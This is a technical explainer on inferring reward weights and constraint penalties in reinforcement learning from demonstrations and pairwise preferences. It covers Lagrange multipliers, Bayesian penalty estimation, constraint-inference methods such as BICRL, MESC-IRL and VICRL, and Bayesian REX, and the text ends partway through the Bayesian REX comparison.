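# Learning reward weights and constraint penalties from demonstrations and preferences

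## Rewards, constraints and penalties: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. It uses a record of how someone drives, or someone's judgement that one drive was better than another, to estimate a reward function, which gives every situation a numerical score. Inverse constraint learning estimates the rules a person follows while pursuing a goal. Most real tasks have both goals and rules, and some rules matter much more than others, so a full estimate is a set of numbers giving the value of the task and the penalty for each kind of violation.

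*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a small simulation in which a point-mass robot, in effect a moving dot, has to reach a goal in the top right corner of a flat map. The robot loses 10 units of reward for each time step it spends in an orange region and 100 for each step in a red region. The learning algorithm has to estimate both penalties, which it is not given, from example runs that an expert has sorted into good, bad and very bad.

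On a toy map, a designer could type in the numbers. This is harder in real settings, and *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) compares the difficulty to that of designing a reward function by hand. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway. The right gap between cars is short in slow, dense traffic and long in fast, sparse traffic or bad weather, and few drivers could write down the function they use.

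A robot needs to learn how bad each region is, as well as which regions are bad. Suppose something blocks every clean route, and the robot must take either three steps in the orange region or one step in the red. Under the true penalties, the orange route totals 30 and the red route totals 100. A robot that has learned only that both regions are forbidden can't tell which route is better, and if it counts violations it will go through the red. Papadimitriou and Brown make the same point with a self-driving car, for which avoiding pedestrians matters far more than avoiding tree branches.

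### States, features and the two parts of the reward

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function r. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory supplied by a person or an expert policy. The cumulative reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Many papers multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

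A feature is a measured property of a state. The point-mass robot has four: the inverse of its distance from the goal, an indicator that equals 1 inside the orange region and 0 elsewhere, the same indicator for the red region, and an indicator that equals 1 until the robot reaches the goal. The reward in state s is a weighted sum of the feature values φ(s), with weights [1, −10, −100, −1]. The last weight subtracts 1 from the reward for every step the robot takes to reach the goal.

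Papadimitriou and Brown split these weights into a nominal part w_n, which describes the task, and a penalty part w_p, which describes the constraints:

r(s) = (w_n + w_p)·φ(s)

Here w_n = [1, 0, 0, −1] and w_p = [0, −10, −100, 0]. The algorithm receives w_n and infers w_p. In the full model, each feature also has a variable that switches its penalty on or off, so the algorithm estimates separately whether a feature is a constraint and how large its penalty is.

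Most of the constraint-inference literature assumes that the nominal reward is observable and infers only the constraints, partly because behaviour alone does not separate the two. A driver who never turns down a certain street may be obeying a rule or may have no reason to go there, and Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Assuming a known reward also fixes a unit for the penalties. Doubling every weight leaves the order of all trajectories unchanged, so a penalty of 10 has no meaning on its own. With a known living cost of 1, it means that one step in the orange region is as bad as ten steps of delay. Any error in the assumed nominal reward therefore causes an error in the inferred severity.

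### Hard constraints, prices and budgets

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c, kept apart from the reward, and a limit ε on how much cost a policy may incur. If violations cost 1 and everything else costs 0, then ε = 0 gives a hard constraint, one that the agent may never violate. With ε above 0 the agent has a budget, usually on the average over many runs:

E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ε

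Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint, since some runs may exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough below it. Papadimitriou and Brown instead use "soft" to mean that every violation subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, with no limit on violations. An agent facing only this penalty will violate the rule every time the gain exceeds the penalty, whereas an agent under a limit has to stop when its average reaches ε, however much it could gain by going on.

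Budgets come in several forms. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven, including limits on the average cost, limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and limits that must hold with probability 1. The choice matters because the same average can correspond to very different probabilities of an unsafe run. A robot that enters the unsafe region for one step in every tenth run averages 0.1 unsafe steps per run, and so does a robot that spends a hundred steps there in one run out of a thousand. The probability of an unsafe run is 10% for the first robot and 0.1% for the second. The probability of entering the region can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a tight enough budget on the average also caps the probability, with some loss of performance.

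A budget on expected cost is still the common formulation, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a cap on collision probability is not equivalent to such a budget, and they extend a training method to cover both. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

### What a Lagrange multiplier has to do with severity

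Budgets and prices are mathematically close, which makes it tempting to treat them as the same thing. Write R for cumulative reward and C for cumulative cost. The constrained problem is to maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] ≤ ε. The Lagrangian method moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − ε)

The policy π maximises this expression and λ minimises it. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers the objective without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the policy stays within the budget, the minimising λ makes the penalty term zero. Because expected sums add, the expression equals the expected sum of r − λc plus the constant λε. For any fixed λ, the agent therefore faces an ordinary task with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse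 Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the underlying theorem that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value, provided that some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget. Papadimitriou and Brown base their model on this formulation and interpret the multiplier as the average penalty for a violation.

A multiplier nevertheless measures how scarce permission to violate a constraint is in one task under one limit, rather than how severe a violation is. Suppose that a shortcut across the orange region saves 8 units of nominal reward from half of the robot's starting points and 3 units from the other half, and that each crossing uses 1 unit of budget. With a budget of 0.25 crossings per run, the robot should cross only where it saves 8, and extra budget would add reward at a rate of 8 per unit, so λ = 8. With a budget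 of 0.75, the robot can take every 8-unit shortcut and some of the 3-unit ones, so λ = 3. Above one crossing per run, λ is 0. The multiplier changes with the budget even though the orange region stays the same. An owner who thinks a crossing does 10 units of harm would want the robot to make none of these crossings under any budget, but would want it to cross if a shortcut saved 15.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give an even simpler example. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x ≤ ε, and its multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²). The multiplier is about 0.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 1.3 when ε is 0.8, so here loosening the limit makes it larger. No fixed penalty coefficient gives the constrained solution, because the minimiser is x = π/2, which violates the constraint, when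 the coefficient is below 1, and x = 0 when it is above 1. More generally, they argue that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off without controlling the resulting level of violation, and that a coefficient tuned on one task rarely suits another. They accept penalties for soft preferences but want explicit constraints for non-negotiable requirements.

A related problem arises in decision processes. If the robot above receives a fixed penalty of 8 per crossing, then from the 8-unit starting points it earns the same total reward whether it always crosses or never does, so it may exceed its budget even though the penalty is correct. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that this is typical. The best policy under a constraint may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary reward always has at least one deterministic optimum, so maximising the merged reward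 need not solve the original problem. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the best probability of obeying the constraint also depends on how often the agent starts in each state. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a constrained problem whose optimal policy no weighted combination of the rewards can produce.

The practical concern for inference is that a learned penalty may not transfer to a new setting. Yue and colleagues describe two routes, one earning a reward of 2 through a forbidden state and one earning 1 around it. The expert takes the safe route, and a penalty of 1 + β, for any small positive β, explains this choice. In a new setting where the forbidden route earns 2 + β and the safe one 1 − β, the agent takes the forbidden route because it is worth 1 after the penalty. The same problem occurred in their four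 grid-world experiments, where the reward at the goal was 1 during learning and between 2 and 15 afterwards, and the agent's movements also became noisier. The transferred penalties gave unsafe policies, while separately learned cost functions kept the cost close to zero. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) had already argued that a learned reward can incorporate safety, but that rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the learner treats safety explicitly.

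This is only a limited argument against penalties, because the rule in the two-route example was hard, and no finite penalty reproduces a hard rule in every task. If the true penalty for crossing is finite, then crossing is correct when the gain is large enough, and the mistake was using 1 + β, which was only the smallest penalty that fitted. Yue and colleagues concede that, for soft constraints, a transferred cost function also loses its guarantee, although it is more robust to changes in the reward than a transferred penalty.

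### Bayes' rule with one unknown penalty

If many penalties fit, a single best-fitting number hides most of what matters. Bayesian methods keep all the candidates and attach a probability to each. For weights w and data D,

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) P(w)

The prior P(w) is the belief about the weights w before seeing the data D. The likelihood P(D | w) is the probability of the data if w were the true weights, and its form depends on whether the person gives demonstrations or comparisons. The posterior P(w | D) is the belief about the weights after seeing the data.

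In a simple example, the only unknown is the penalty k for crossing the orange region once. A person steering the robot takes a detour that reduces the nominal reward by 5 units instead of crossing. People are not perfectly consistent, so we model the probability of that choice as 1/(1 + e^−(k−5)), which is one half when k is 5 and close to 1 when k is much larger. The prior makes large penalties less probable than small ones, with density proportional to e^(−k/10) and hence a mean of 10. The posterior is proportional to the product of the choice probability and the prior density.

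The posterior rises steeply around 5, peaks at about 7.2 and then falls slowly. The peak is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable value. The posterior mean, the average over the distribution, is about 14.7, twice as large, because of the long tail to the right. The choice of estimate can change what the robot does. If the next detour lowers the reward by 10, a robot planning with the MAP estimate crosses the orange region and a robot planning with the mean goes round it. Since cumulative reward is linear in the weights, the mean is the right summary for an agent that maximises expected reward. An agent that must also account for bad cases needs more information about the distribution than either estimate provides.

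A computer can evaluate the posterior on a grid when there is one unknown, but with dozens of weights the grid becomes too large to evaluate. The usual tool is then Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior. The algorithm starts at some value, say k = 7, and proposes a small random change. It always accepts a move to a more probable value. It accepts a move to a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior density to the current one, which is about 0.91 for a step up to 9 and 0.41 for a step down to 4. The constant that would make the posterior sum to 1 cancels in this ratio, so it doesn't have to be computed. After enough steps, the chain has visited each range of values in proportion to its posterior probability.

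Papadimitriou and Brown's algorithm works this way on several features at once. At each iteration it picks a feature at random, either flips its on-off variable or adds Gaussian noise to its penalty, and compares the likelihood before and after. It reports the MAP weights, but methods differ in which estimate they report. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws MCMC samples of the reward and takes either the MAP or the mean from them. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes methods that approximate the exact posterior over constraints, which has no closed form, with a simpler distribution and return the mean of that simpler distribution. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer a posterior over constraints, whereas earlier work produced only a point estimate.

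The prior in the orange-region example was arbitrary. If its mean is 50 instead of 10, the same single observation gives a MAP estimate of 8.9 instead of 7.2 and a posterior mean of about 55 instead of 14.7. One accepted detour sets a lower bound on the penalty but no upper bound, so the posterior above that bound comes almost entirely from the prior.

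## What demonstrations alone say about penalties

If one detour doesn't determine the size of a penalty, whether observing more detours would help depends on the likelihood. Most methods use one of two likelihood formulas, which assign a probability either to each action or to each whole trajectory.

### Likelihoods for actions and for trajectories

The action formula comes from Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, so is not exploring, and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. The second assumption makes the actions independent once the reward is fixed, and the likelihood of a whole record becomes a product with one factor per state-action pair. Each factor is a softmax:

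P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q\*(s, a; w)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b; w))

Here Q\*(s, a; w) is the expected cumulative reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, under weights w. The rationality parameter β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random. If one action is 2 units better than its only alternative, the expert takes it with probability 0.88 when β = 1 and 0.998 when β = 3.

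Q\* depends on the whole reward function, so each candidate w poses a new planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's MCMC sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces the work by keeping the optimal policy for the current weights. While that policy stays optimal, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and quick to compute. The sampler plans again only when another action's Q-value exceeds that of the policy's action, and it starts from the old policy, which usually needs only a few corrections. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead samples Q-values and computes the rewards from them, which takes much less computation than the reverse.

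Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated expert. One had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less reward. But the rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, so the test had no rare state with a penalty far larger than everything else. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the softmax was an effective model of human behaviour.

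The trajectory formula, due to Ziebart and colleagues (2008), is the maximum-entropy likelihood:

P(τ | w) = exp(β R(τ; w)) / Z(w)

R(τ; w) is the cumulative reward of the trajectory, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every feasible trajectory. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that reproduce the expert's average feature counts, so it adds the least structure beyond those averages. The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes depend on chance, it would treat a lucky outcome as something the expert chose. A variant based on causal entropy avoids this by returning to a softmax over actions, with a value function that averages over chance events and allows for the expert's later inconsistency.

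### Ten detours and one violation

Suppose that a person repeatedly has to choose between violating a constraint and taking a detour that forgoes 4 units of nominal reward. The penalty is p and β = 1. With only these two options, both formulas give

P(detour) = 1/(1 + exp(4 − p))

The table compares two records of ten choices. In one the person always takes the detour, and in the other the person commits a single violation.

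| Penalty p | P(detour) | Likelihood of ten detours | Likelihood of nine detours and one violation, in a given order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 6.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 × 10⁻⁴² |

Ten detours are strong evidence against a penalty of 2, but they favour a penalty of 100 over a penalty of 8 by a factor of only about 1.2. More detours only raise the lower bound on the penalty, and they do so slowly. A hundred flawless detours raise the factor to about 6, but they favour a penalty of 100 over a penalty of 12 by only 3%. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the penalty is infinite in every case.

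With one violation, the likelihood instead peaks where the predicted violation rate equals the observed 10%, at p = 4 + ln 9, or about 6.2. It is 2.5 times lower at a penalty of 8 and about 10⁴⁰ times lower at a penalty of 100. An approximate 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 9.1, compared with 5.6 to infinity for the record with no violations.

The effect on a Bayesian estimate is just as large. With a uniform prior between 0 and 20, ten detours give a posterior mean of about 13. If the prior extends to 100, the mean is about 53. With one violation in the record, the mean is about 6.7 under either prior. When many rewards fit the behaviour equally well, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) proposes planning with the centroid of a bounded subset of them, estimated from demonstrations alone. This gives a definite policy, but if a penalty has only a lower bound, the centroid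 still depends on where the subset ends.

Demonstrations can give an upper bound on the penalty even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. If a consistent person takes every detour that lowers their reward by 4 and refuses every detour that lowers it by 8, their penalty is between 4 and 8. Taking a risk can also give an upper bound. Suppose walking beside a forbidden region for five steps carries a 1% chance per step of slipping into it, and a wider path lowers the reward by 2. The total risk is about 5%, so the wider path is worth taking only if the penalty exceeds about 40. Someone who walks beside the region therefore shows that their penalty is at most about 40, even if they never slip. Demonstrations give only a lower bound when the demonstrator always takes the safer option, as experts usually do in demonstrations.

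The estimate of 6.2 also depends on the model, which here assumes β = 1. In general, the estimate is 4 + (ln 9)/β, so the same record implies a penalty of 8.4 if β = 0.5 and 5.1 if β = 2. A record with detours of different lengths can determine β as well. If the same person violates the rule in 45% of choices when the detour lowers the reward by 6, the two violation rates together fit only β ≈ 1 and p ≈ 6.2.

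The inferred penalty also depends on which of the two formulas is used. Suppose three equally good routes lead through the region and one leads around it. The trajectory formula counts each route separately, which makes the detour less probable for any given penalty, so one violation in ten implies a penalty of 7.3. The action formula, applied where the routes divide, uses only the best continuation on each side and still gives 6.2.

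### Finding hard constraints by elimination

Much of the work on constraint inference started with hard constraints, which are never violated and so have no penalty size to infer. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the nominal reward as known and look for the states, actions or features that an expert must have treated as forbidden. Adding a constraint makes some trajectories infeasible but leaves the reward of each demonstration unchanged, so it changes only the denominator Z of the likelihood. The best constraint therefore rules out trajectories with as much total probability as possible under the nominal model, without ruling out any demonstration.

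Suppose that without constraints the model predicts a route through the middle of a room 60% of the time, a route along the top wall 10% of the time and a long way round 30% of the time. The person takes the long way in all ten demonstrations. Forbidding the middle raises the predicted probability of the long way from 30% to 75%, while forbidding the top wall raises it only to 33%. The ten demonstrations are therefore about 3,300 times more likely if the middle is forbidden than if the top wall is.

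This criterion, applied without limit, would forbid everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that with a greedy search, which at each step forbids the single state, action or feature that rules out the most remaining probability. The search stops when another constraint barely reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the demonstrated and predicted trajectories. The chosen constraints always rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size would.

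The first experiment used a 9-by-9 grid in which the reward was negative distance. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom right corner would rarely make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the inferred constraints matched the data closely, but many of them were false. In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had learned its nominal reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. It located the obstacle but marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered and added three spurious ones.

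A constraint survives this procedure only if every demonstration respects it. The record with nine detours and one violation gave the best estimate of a finite penalty, but it would make the algorithm discard the constraint. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and suggest future work on rules that people generally respect.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to continuous states and actions, where an algorithm cannot list the candidates one by one. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a neural network estimates the probability that each action is permissible in each state, and an additional term discourages it from forbidding too much. Anwar and colleagues found that the learned constraints transferred to agents with different bodies or reward functions. The constraints were still hard, so a network output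 of 0.1 means that an action is very likely forbidden but doesn't indicate how bad it would be.

### One penalty for an unknown set of constraints

Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), the method of Papadimitriou and colleagues, introduces a finite penalty. Its unknowns are a list of ones and zeros, one per state, which marks the constrained states, and a single number that applies to all of them. The sampler repeats four steps:

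1. Propose a new constraint set or a new penalty.
2. Subtract the penalty from the nominal reward in every constrained state and solve the resulting planning problem.
3. Compute the probability of the demonstrated actions under the solution, using a softmax.
4. Accept or reject the proposal according to the ratio of posterior densities.

The samples yield a MAP estimate or a posterior mean for both the constraint set and the penalty. Because the penalty is finite, demonstrations that enter a constrained state have a low but nonzero probability, so the method tolerates imperfect experts. The likelihood has a separate factor for each action, so the method also works with fragments of trajectories and even unconnected state-action pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer policies than with earlier methods.

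Step 2 takes the most computation. A chain of 10,000 proposals requires solving 10,000 planning problems, and even a 9-by-9 grid has 2⁸¹ possible constraint sets. A hierarchical version splits the domain into smaller regions, infers the constraints in each and combines the results. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the method has mainly been shown to work with discrete states, and they consider extending it to continuous states an open problem. Papadimitriou later developed a preference-based method, and the first advantage he lists for it in his doctoral thesis, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, is that it needs no new policy at each iteration.

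The shared penalty has its own drawback when rules differ in severity. For example, a person might face ten choices at an orange region and ten at a red one, where avoiding the region lowers reward by 4 units each time. If the person enters the orange region once and the red region never, separate estimates would give a penalty of 6.2 for orange and only a lower bound for red. A single penalty fitted to one violation in twenty choices would be 4 + ln 19, or 6.9, for both. The red estimate then comes almost entirely from behaviour around the orange region.

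### A penalty for each feature

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) drops the shared penalty. Its method, MESC-IRL, represents the reward under constraints as the nominal reward minus a residual that has a separate weight for each state, action and feature. It can therefore assign a small penalty to one kind of violation and a large one to another.

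The method finds these weights by gradient ascent on the maximum-entropy likelihood. For a feature that counts violations, the gradient with respect to its penalty is

(violations the model predicts) − (violations in the demonstrations)

The penalty rises when the model predicts more violations than the expert committed and falls when it predicts fewer. It stops changing when the two numbers match. In the detour example with one violation in ten, the penalty settles at 6.2.

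If the demonstrations contain no violations, the penalty estimate never converges. The predicted number of violations is always slightly above zero, so the penalty keeps rising, by less at each step. Starting from zero and using a step size of 1 on the average log-likelihood, the estimate in the detour example reaches about 11 after a thousand steps and 18 after a million. Both numbers depend on how long the program ran, so neither measures the severity of the constraint. A prior or a regularisation term would make the estimate converge, but would also determine the final value.

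Glazier and colleagues tested the method on random grids with six blue cells, six green cells and six constrained cells. Each straight move reduced the reward by 4, and reaching the goal added 10. In the version with chance events, actions failed 10% of the time. They drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations. False positives, or inferred constraints that didn't exist, became rare even with small sets, and the predicted trajectories came close to the demonstrated ones. In a comparison on hard constraints, the method performed about as well as Scobee and Sastry's. In a transfer test on 50 grids, an agent that started with penalties learned on another grid earned more reward and learned faster than one that started from scratch.

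These results support the claim that the method can find constraints, but they provide little evidence about whether it can measure penalties, because Glazier and colleagues set every true penalty to 50. They also converted each learned penalty into a probability that the constraint exists before counting false positives, and they counted false positives only where no constraint existed. An estimate of 200 for a true penalty of 50 would therefore not have counted as an error. It would hardly have changed the KL divergence between predicted and demonstrated trajectories either, for the same reason that ten detours hardly distinguish a penalty of 8 from one of 100. Because each move lost the agent 4 units, it should have taken a detour of up to twelve extra steps to avoid losing 50, so the demonstrations probably contained few deliberate violations.

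False negatives were left out on purpose, for a reason that also applies to severity. If no sensible path goes near a blocked corner of the grid, no demonstration can show that it is blocked, let alone how bad it would be to enter.

### Distributions over feasibility

Sampling one constraint set after another is impractical for a robot with dozens of continuous measurements. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) instead uses variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. In its method, VICRL, each state-action pair has a feasibility φ between 0 and 1, which measures how far the action should be allowed. For each pair, a neural network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over φ. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.05,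 so the network can represent uncertainty separately from its best guess. Training rewards a good fit to the demonstrations and penalizes the distribution's distance from a Beta prior.

Feasibility barely distinguishes serious violations by severity. The likelihood multiplies exp(reward) by the feasibility φ, which has the same effect as subtracting a penalty of −ln φ from the reward. A penalty of 6.2 corresponds to φ = 0.002, a penalty of 8 to φ = 0.0003, and a penalty of 100 to a φ of practically zero. During planning, the agent receives a cost of 1 − φ, which is nearly 1 in all three cases. The width of the posterior therefore mostly reflects doubt about whether an action is allowed.

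The benchmark contains five simulated robot tasks, each with a limit on the robot's position, and two highway tasks built from 3,041 recorded traffic scenarios. One highway task limits speed to 40 metres per second, and the other requires staying at least 20 metres from other cars. Liu and colleagues trained agents with the true constraints and kept only their runs without violations as demonstrations. The comparison covered three methods that produce a point estimate. One adds the logarithm of a learned classifier's output to the reward, one trains a binary classifier and plans under the resulting constraint, and the third is the maximum-entropy approach developed in work from Scobee and Sastry to Anwar and colleagues. The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which the learned policy broke the true constraint.

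| Task | Classifier as penalty | Binary classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The variational method had a lower violation rate than the maximum-entropy point estimate in six of the seven tasks, although the difference in the Walker task was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution, since the agent has to satisfy every constraint sampled from the posterior. The method that used the classifier as a penalty had the fewest violations in the two highway tasks but drove badly, with rewards of −19.3 and −17.0, against −0.9 and 4.6 for the variational method. Even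 with flawless demonstrations, the best of these methods had violation rates well above zero in four of the seven tasks.

A designer can also use a posterior to choose how cautious to be. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses one to output a constraint at least as strict as the true one with a chosen level of confidence. Other work has moved towards simpler estimates. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen and colleagues (2024) found that a simpler procedure built on ordinary reward inference matched or outperformed the more elaborate constraint methods on a set of continuous-control tasks. That is a point in favour of plain penalties when the robot will work in the setting it learned from, though Yue and colleagues showed how such penalties can fail in a new one.

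### Which violations carry information

Many of these methods treat a violation in the demonstrations as contamination. Liu and colleagues measured the effect in their benchmark by making the expert take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. In the Half-Cheetah task, the learned policies broke the constraint more often as this share increased. Performance worsened most for the two classifier-based methods and least for the maximum-entropy method, though it also fell sharply for the latter at 80%.

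A softmax model cannot be relied on to estimate severity well from violations like these. A violation is informative when its probability depends on what the person stood to gain, and the probability of a random action doesn't. If the true penalty is 100 and a clumsy demonstrator slips into the forbidden region in one choice out of ten, the formula from the detour example returns 6.2, which would make a grave violation look much less serious than it is. Careless data can therefore set far too low an upper limit on the penalty, which the safest-looking data leave unbounded.

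Varying how much reward the demonstrator loses by complying can help distinguish slips from a low penalty. Suppose the demonstrator breaks the rule in 10% of choices both when the detour reduces reward by 4 and when it reduces reward by 1. With β = 1, these rates imply penalties of 6.2 and 3.2, respectively. A demonstrator with a fixed penalty of 6.2 would break the rule in only about 0.5% of choices with the smaller detour. The constant rate therefore points to slips, which would no longer count as evidence of a low penalty if the model included a separate slip probability. This check requires demonstrations with more than one size of detour.

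## Learning penalties from ranked pairs and groups of trajectories

A researcher who asks a person to compare trajectories can choose the sizes of the detours, rather than wait for different sizes to come up in demonstrations. The researcher shows the person two recorded trajectories, for example one that crosses the orange region and one that goes round it, and asks which is better. The person can judge a violation without committing one, and the recordings can include behaviour that no expert would produce.

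### From reward to the probability of a preference

The usual likelihood for such answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. One derivation starts from a person whose impression u of a trajectory contains some random error:

u(τ) = βR(τ) + ε

R(τ) is the cumulative reward, and the person prefers the trajectory that makes the better impression. In *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020) use this form for ranking problems such as recommendations and draw each error independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, where the probability that an error falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

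Write a for βR(τ₁) and b for βR(τ₂). If the first impression has the value x, the second falls below it with probability exp(−e^(b−x)). Averaging over x gives the probability of τ₁ ≻ τ₂, which means that the person prefers τ₁:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = ∫ e^(a−x) exp(−e^(a−x)) exp(−e^(b−x)) dx

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the right-hand side into e^a ∫ exp(−t(e^a + e^b)) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity. The integral is 1/(e^a + e^b), so

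P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)]))

The likelihood of a preference between two trajectories looks like the maximum-entropy likelihood with only those two in the denominator, so it needs no planning. The likelihood of a demonstration has to account for everything the demonstrator could have done instead, whereas a person comparing two recordings chooses only between those two. If the reward is linear in the features, R(τ) is w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of the feature values along the trajectory. Once these sums are computed and stored, testing a new set of weights takes one dot product per trajectory, with no simulator or model of how the environment responds.

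Because the likelihood depends only on the recorded trajectories, a set of weights can rank all of them correctly and still give a high reward to bad behaviour that nobody recorded.

Comparisons can set both a lower and an upper limit on a penalty. Suppose a person answers twenty questions, each comparing one crossing of the orange region with one detour. In ten of them, the detour lowers the nominal reward by 4, and the person always prefers the detour. In the other ten, it lowers the reward by 10, and the person always prefers the crossing. With β = 1, the likelihood peaks at a penalty of 7, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 5.1 to 8.9. Ten flawless detours in a demonstration gave an interval with no upper limit. The upper limit here comes from the ten answers favoring the crossing, so the researcher has to ask about detours that are too long to be worth taking.

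### Bayesian REX

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) used this likelihood to make Bayesian reward inference practical for video games. The method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), infers one reward function and does not separate the task from the constraints. It accepts any set of pairwise preferences, without a complete ranking.

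For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues started with 12 recordings of mediocre play, ranked by quality, which give 66 pairs. They trained a neural network to compress the game screen into 64 numbers, using the rankings and side tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen or the action that led from one screen to the next. They then froze the network and treated the 64 numbers as features, so only 64 weights remained to infer. Scoring the 12 recordings under a new set of weights takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.

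The sampler adds Gaussian noise to the current weights, rescales the resulting vector to length 1, and accepts or rejects it by the usual MCMC rule. It produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample from ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the method of Ramachandran and Amir, would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor, at which rate 100,000 samples would take over a century.

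Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian IRL with Bayesian REX on small grids, where both methods are feasible. They gave Bayesian IRL optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX the same number of ranked suboptimal trajectories. They then measured how much reward the resulting policies lost relative to the best possible policy, averaged over 100 random grids.

| Trajectories | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
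| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked suboptimal trajectories | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Two ranked trajectories are nearly useless because they contain only one comparison, whereas two optimal demonstrations contain up to 40 choices of action. With ten or more trajectories, rankings of poor behaviour did as well as optimal demonstrations. When both methods had only optimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX had to create its comparisons by ranking random behaviour below them, and Bayesian IRL was clearly better with more than five demonstrations.

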